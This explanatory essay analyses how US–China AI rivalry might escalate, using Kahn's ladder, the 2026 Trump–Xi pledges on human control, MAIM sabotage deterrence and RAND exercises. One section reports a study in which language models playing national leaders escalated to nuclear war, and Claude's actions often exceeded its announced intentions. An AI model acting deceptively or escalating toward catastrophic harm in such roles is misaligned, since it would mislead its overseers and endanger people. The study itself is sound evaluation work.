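Corporate advertising can still reach Beijing, and Kahn's test for what belongs on the lowest rungs covers moves that play on the fear of accidental escalation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they read corporate advertising the same way, they could mistake a company's sales pitch for a statement of US policy.

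Some official American language has reached Chinese listeners. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the opening line made it harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The plan is a formal executive announcement of national policy, so it has the form of a rung 3 declaration, although it mostly instructs American agencies.

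Speaking to a home audience can make a message to a rival more credible because, in Fearon's account, that audience punishes a leader who backs down. But voters can punish only a failure they can recognize. Some American officials have defined winning as reaching AGI first, and others as having the world run on American technology. A president who had promised to win could choose whichever definition suited the results.

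It is harder to establish whether the rhetoric has frightened Chinese leaders. Transformer notes that AI+, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not made a concerted move to centralize its compute, which a state-led rush to build AGI would require. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." This could mean that Chinese leaders discount American race talk, or that they want other things from AI. Either way, the rhetoric has weakened the case for cooperation more visibly than it has made China feel less secure.

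### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In September 2026 Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments reached several understandings about AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports the incident channel and the work on military communications.

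The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and this time the record on AI is much thinner. The fullest American account comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, he listed the agreement on military AI among the major achievements of the trip. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.)

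Without a text, it is hard to say what the two sides agreed. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that both sides had ruled out launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second rule is much narrower, so a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second.

Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI, but vaguer because it does not say which decisions a human must make. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained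 how the arrangement will work.

The accounts are compatible and may well reflect a real understanding. But a cabinet member's remarks on television are not a solemn and formal declaration in Kahn's sense. They also bind the two governments very weakly, because neither has specific wording it can accuse the other of breaking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the pledge in writing.

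The declarations on rung 3 of Kahn's ladder show resolve, as Congress did in 1955 when it authorized the defense of Taiwan. In a joint promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, each side tells the other what it will refrain from doing. Such a promise can be as solemn as a threat, but it would not be a step up the ladder, because it works to reduce the fear that subcrisis maneuvering exploits. The September understandings also work to reduce that fear, so they do not belong on rung 3 even though they were in writing.

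The reassurance came in the same week that the US tightened its rules on remote access to chips, and in the same interview Bessent said American labs must keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, but Chinese officials have no particular reason to treat the two as separate.

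### Can a promise of restraint be credible?

Patell and Guest examine a promise that is much harder to make credible. They imagine that the US is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival, and ask how it might convince those states that it would not do so. If the US fails to convince them, a frightened rival might attack first. Patell and Guest assume only that a rival might come to believe in such an advantage, not that the advantage is possible.

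The model shows why ordinary costly signals do badly here. In an invented example, an aggressive state would gain 100 units by exploiting its advantage. If it has tied its hands with a penalty of 30 for breaking its promise, it still gains 70 by breaking it. With a penalty of 120, it would lose 20, so it keeps its promise.

Suppose the state instead spends the same 120 at the start. It ends up at minus 20 if it exploits the advantage and at minus 120 if it does not, so it chooses to exploit the advantage. The 120 is gone either way and cannot change that choice. The spending also does not reveal good intentions, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to pay for time to finish its AI. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

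In the basic version of the model, tying hands never shows the rival whether it faces an aggressive state. It reassures the rival only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, so that even an aggressive state holds back. In the example of the warnings, by contrast, the penalty made a statement believable by discouraging bluffers from making it.

A large enough penalty for breaking a promise is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the US gained by it. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country that had become so powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their minds once domination is within reach. A sincere promise today is weak evidence about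 whether either will happen.

Diplomacy alone is "cheap talk" by their account, though they see some value in it. Regular meetings renew assurances as governments change, and provide a place to negotiate stronger ones. The AI dialogue agreed in September could serve this purpose. They suggest several further measures that the US could begin soon, and each has a weakness:

- **AI systems:** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But nobody can yet make models follow such documents reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can cheaply undo the training.
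- **Congress:** A law could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording would matter a great deal. One earlier bill covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an attack with AI-derived weapons might be over sooner.
- **Secret weapons programs:** The Pentagon could allow closer oversight of weapons developed with AI. Announcing this might also tell rivals that such weapons were on the way.

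Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising in principle. The US might keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the US attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a cash deposit, this arrangement could continue indefinitely, because the US could keep using the chips. However, the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful country might take them back by force. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept any such arrangement today.

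The boldest option is to make the attack impossible, for instance by building only AI that lacks the dangerous abilities. A rival would then have to verify that no secret data center was training something else and that the permitted AI was not helping to invent new weapons. Current verification methods are not good enough to confirm this.

Their conclusion is more hopeful than this list suggests, because a real rival would be unsure that such an advantage was possible, that the US would get it, or that the US would use it to destroy anyone. Even partial reassurance might then be enough to make a preventive attack seem not worth the risk. This seems right, but it also means that the promise would be weakest when the US was visibly pulling ahead, which is when it would matter most.

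The Shenzhen pledge would do little to ease the fear of a deliberate attack. Human control makes an accidental launch less likely, but a human can still order an attack. The US could make the pledge somewhat more binding by writing it into the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Patell and Guest suggest amending that directive as a public sign of restraint, but they warn that rivals might take an amendment as evidence that the US had discovered new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work.

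## Does the ladder describe how the AI rivalry could become a crisis?

The United States and China could go on exchanging export controls and statements for years without a crisis. Analysts who fear a crisis mostly think one would start if a government came to believe that its rival would soon have superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They often describe what would follow as an escalation ladder, but theirs begins with spying and sabotage and mostly leaves out the diplomatic moves on the lowest rungs of Kahn's.

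### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who placed the "AI War" advertisement. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage will discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

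MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the forecast by supposing that the US leads in AI and China is the saboteur. The argument then needs three claims to hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence (70 percent likely, in Delaney's estimate).
- If so, China sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
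- If both of these hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

These probabilities multiply to about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can think each step of the argument is more likely than not to be true and still expect the forecast to be wrong.

MAIM's ladder runs from espionage through cyberattacks to physical strikes. The table gives the nearest place for each step by Kahn's definitions.

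| Step in MAIM | Nearest place on Kahn's ladder | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Before rung 1 | Rivals spy on each other constantly, and a spy usually hopes nobody will notice |
| Covert sabotage | Rung 8 | Kahn meant unattributed violence, and corrupted software may injure nobody |
| Open cyberattack | None | It is too hostile for a lawful gesture, but need not be violent |
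| Physical strikes on data centers | Rung 26 or above | They hit the rival's home territory, but Kahn had nuclear attacks in mind |

A state that followed these steps would skip the gestures and declarations at the bottom of Kahn's ladder, as well as the nuclear ultimatums and the worldwide embargo or blockade that he put between rungs 8 and 26. Delaney mentions sanctions and export controls only in a note, as other ways to apply pressure.

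Hendrycks and his coauthors want rivals to communicate the ladder in advance to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. If a data center suddenly failed, its owner would then have some reason to think the attacker wanted to stop one AI project, not start a general war. By Kahn's definitions, a formal announcement of the ladder would be a solemn declaration, which is rung 3, and a clear case of what he called preventive escalation. MAIM therefore relies on a step that its own ladder leaves out.

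*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers the American side of the problem. According to press accounts, Stokes wants the government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic (physical) options for keeping China from reaching AGI first. The kinetic options include strikes on data centers, which Stokes acknowledges could lead to a general war. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless.

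The report's recommendations are more cautious than that headline. They include AI talks with China, an exercise to test when and how the US might intervene, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Stokes doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Because Stokes's options include diplomacy, they resemble Kahn's ladder more than MAIM's ladder does.

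### Would rivals know when to act?

For MAIM to work, each government must know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments would often misjudge this. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model for far less than comparable American systems cost, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. Development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it.

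A state risks both missing a real bid for dominance and attacking a harmless project. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. In a hypothetical case where 10 of 200 large AI projects are real bids, an agency that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false.

Hendrycks and his coauthors recognize the problem and want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Delaney is fairly optimistic about detection, since progress will probably take months or years and American laboratories are not secure enough to keep China out. But a spy who can monitor a laboratory can often steal from it too. As AI Frontiers points out, the espionage that MAIM needs could therefore itself cause escalation.

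It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Delaney notes that the US could expand its computing capacity in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke China. One reply is that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot.

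Another reply is that China could show its limits by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage. This has some force, particularly since Washington might discount another declaration. Delaney observes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. However, sabotage can communicate a limit only if the victim knows who did it and why, so China would have to choose between hiding its responsibility and sending a message.

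### Could the threat cause the war?

Michael Mazarr's RAND paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must stay ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence. MAIM also gives the leading state a reason to hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival acts could block the attack. AI Frontiers describes a possible spiral in which each side, fearing an attack if it looks close to success, considers attacking first.

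Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney, however, thinks compute is still concentrated enough to sabotage fairly easily. Mazarr's objection is stronger against physical strikes than against cyberattacks, which could delay a project without destroying every site.

Delaney replies that most Americans care more about avoiding war than about dominating the world with AI. China would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to back down. These are good reasons to expect a negotiated settlement if the two governments have time to reach one, but they are less reassuring if AI progress is so fast that each fears losing everything within weeks.

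Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. Because trust is low, Mazarr expects little from the promises alone. The US would also invest in intelligence on foreign AI and keep its own AI from falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to cripple by dispersing and protecting data centers, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to function through disruptions. A similar RAND strategy, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller's "AGI Rideout", would make the AI industry more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it down.

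The two approaches involve nearly opposite precautions. MAIM works best if data centers are visible, isolated and open to sabotage, whereas Mazarr wants to hide some of them and harden others. Hiding data centers could worsen the fear that a rival is close to a breakthrough, but a country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic.

The choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives, a question that also divides the American camps on chip controls. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, with no single moment when one country could disarm the other. If that is right, resilience is clearly the better policy, because an attack would carry enormous risks and prevent little. A sudden jump would leave a government little time to build resilience. Mazarr concedes that leaders might attack because they expected such a jump, even if none was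 coming, but he finds little sign that American or Chinese officials think this way now.

### Where the ladder metaphor fails

Kahn gave a chapter of *On Escalation* to the defects of his ladder metaphor. He knew that states could skip rungs and that the two sides might rank the same act differently. Washington and Beijing already rank the remote-access rule differently. If each side thinks it is holding still while the other climbs, both can end up much higher on the ladder than either intended.

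The US and China also have several disputes, over chips, rare earths, tariffs and Taiwan, while a single ladder suggests only one. A step in one dispute can change the meaning of a step in another. Physical attacks on data centers are not just theoretical, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran was already in conflict with the United States. Delaney similarly thinks that Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had broken out over Taiwan. The most plausible route to a strike on a data center may therefore be a war that starts over something else.

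Secret acts are especially hard to place on the ladder. Kahn's lowest rungs work by manipulating fear, and a state cannot fear an act it never discovers. If sabotage makes a training run fail, the developers may blame a software fault. Even if they find an intruder, they may not know whether the intruder came to observe, steal or sabotage. One government could see the break-in as ordinary friction while the other sees it as preparation for an attack.

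Digital acts are also hard to place on the ladder, even when the attacker is known, because the same method can do very different amounts of damage. A cyberattack may disrupt a company for an afternoon or delay a national AI program for months. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, which makes them easier to start and to misjudge. An analyst would have to rank each attack by its effects and by how the victim understood it, and both may become clear only after the victim has responded.

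### What past crises show

Kahn ranked acts by judgment, while Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, looked for an ordering in the historical record. They used written accounts of 475 international crises from the past century, which expert coders and a language model had broken down into statements and actions. This gave them 15,487 coded events in 7,126 steps, where a step is a sentence that describes at least one event. A statistical model used 140 kinds of behavior and detail to predict how many steps remained before the crisis ended. The researchers counted an act as escalatory if many steps tended to follow it.

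Some of the results fit a ladder. Demands, threats and mobilizations tended to come early in a crisis, while offers, withdrawals and agreements came late. But an ultimatum or a break in negotiations usually meant much of the crisis was still to come, whereas battles and attacks were weaker signs that it was nearing its end. Of all the behaviors, forming a military alliance was the strongest sign of a longer crisis, although the researchers had classed it as cooperative.

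Douglass and colleagues suggest that both sides learn from fighting who is likely to win, while a new alliance makes this less certain. They find only correlations, and a crisis can end quickly because one side has crushed the other, so their results do not mean that violence calms a crisis. Still, an act that ranks high on a ladder of violence can rank low on a ladder of duration. Kahn noticed something similar when he placed a sustained blockade above a limited attack.

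Every dispute in the collection became a crisis, so the study cannot show how often the gestures and declarations on the lowest rungs lead to one. It also measures time by the number of sentences in historians' accounts, which may give more sentences to a tense afternoon than to a quiet month.

### What language models did on a version of Kahn's ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested an adaptation of the ladder with language models acting as national leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. The games simulated nuclear crises between invented states loosely modeled on the Cold War superpowers, not a rivalry over AI.

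On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers or ranking.

The models generally escalated through intermediate steps and treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct boundary. This is weak support for Kahn, because the models may have been repeating his ideas. The prompts mentioned "escalation control", and the models had probably been trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy.

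GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. It was so restrained in the nine games without one that it lost them all to the other models, but it won 75 percent of the twelve games with one. Its median peak of escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale that ended at 1,000. In one game it chose conventional operations on turn 18 and a large nuclear campaign on turn 19.

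A rule that simulated accidents then escalated that campaign to all-out nuclear war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, while Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

Early behavior was also a poor guide to later behavior. Claude's low-level actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its middle-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

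Human leaders might have been far more frightened, and newer models might behave differently. The effect of deadlines still deserves attention, because a government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence soon would face something like a deadline. That comparison goes beyond Payne's evidence, but exercises with human participants give it some support.

### Exercises on AI itself

RAND has run a series of exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

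Another RAND study, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, similarly finds that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets AGI first.

The exercises recorded what people recommended in an imagined emergency, and a president might act differently. But they suggest a weakness in applying Kahn's lower rungs to AI. Gestures and declarations take time to work, because the rival has to notice them, interpret them and decide how to respond. A government could try them one after another if it thought it had a year, but might go straight to sabotage if it thought it had a week. An observer waiting for the early rungs would then get no warning.
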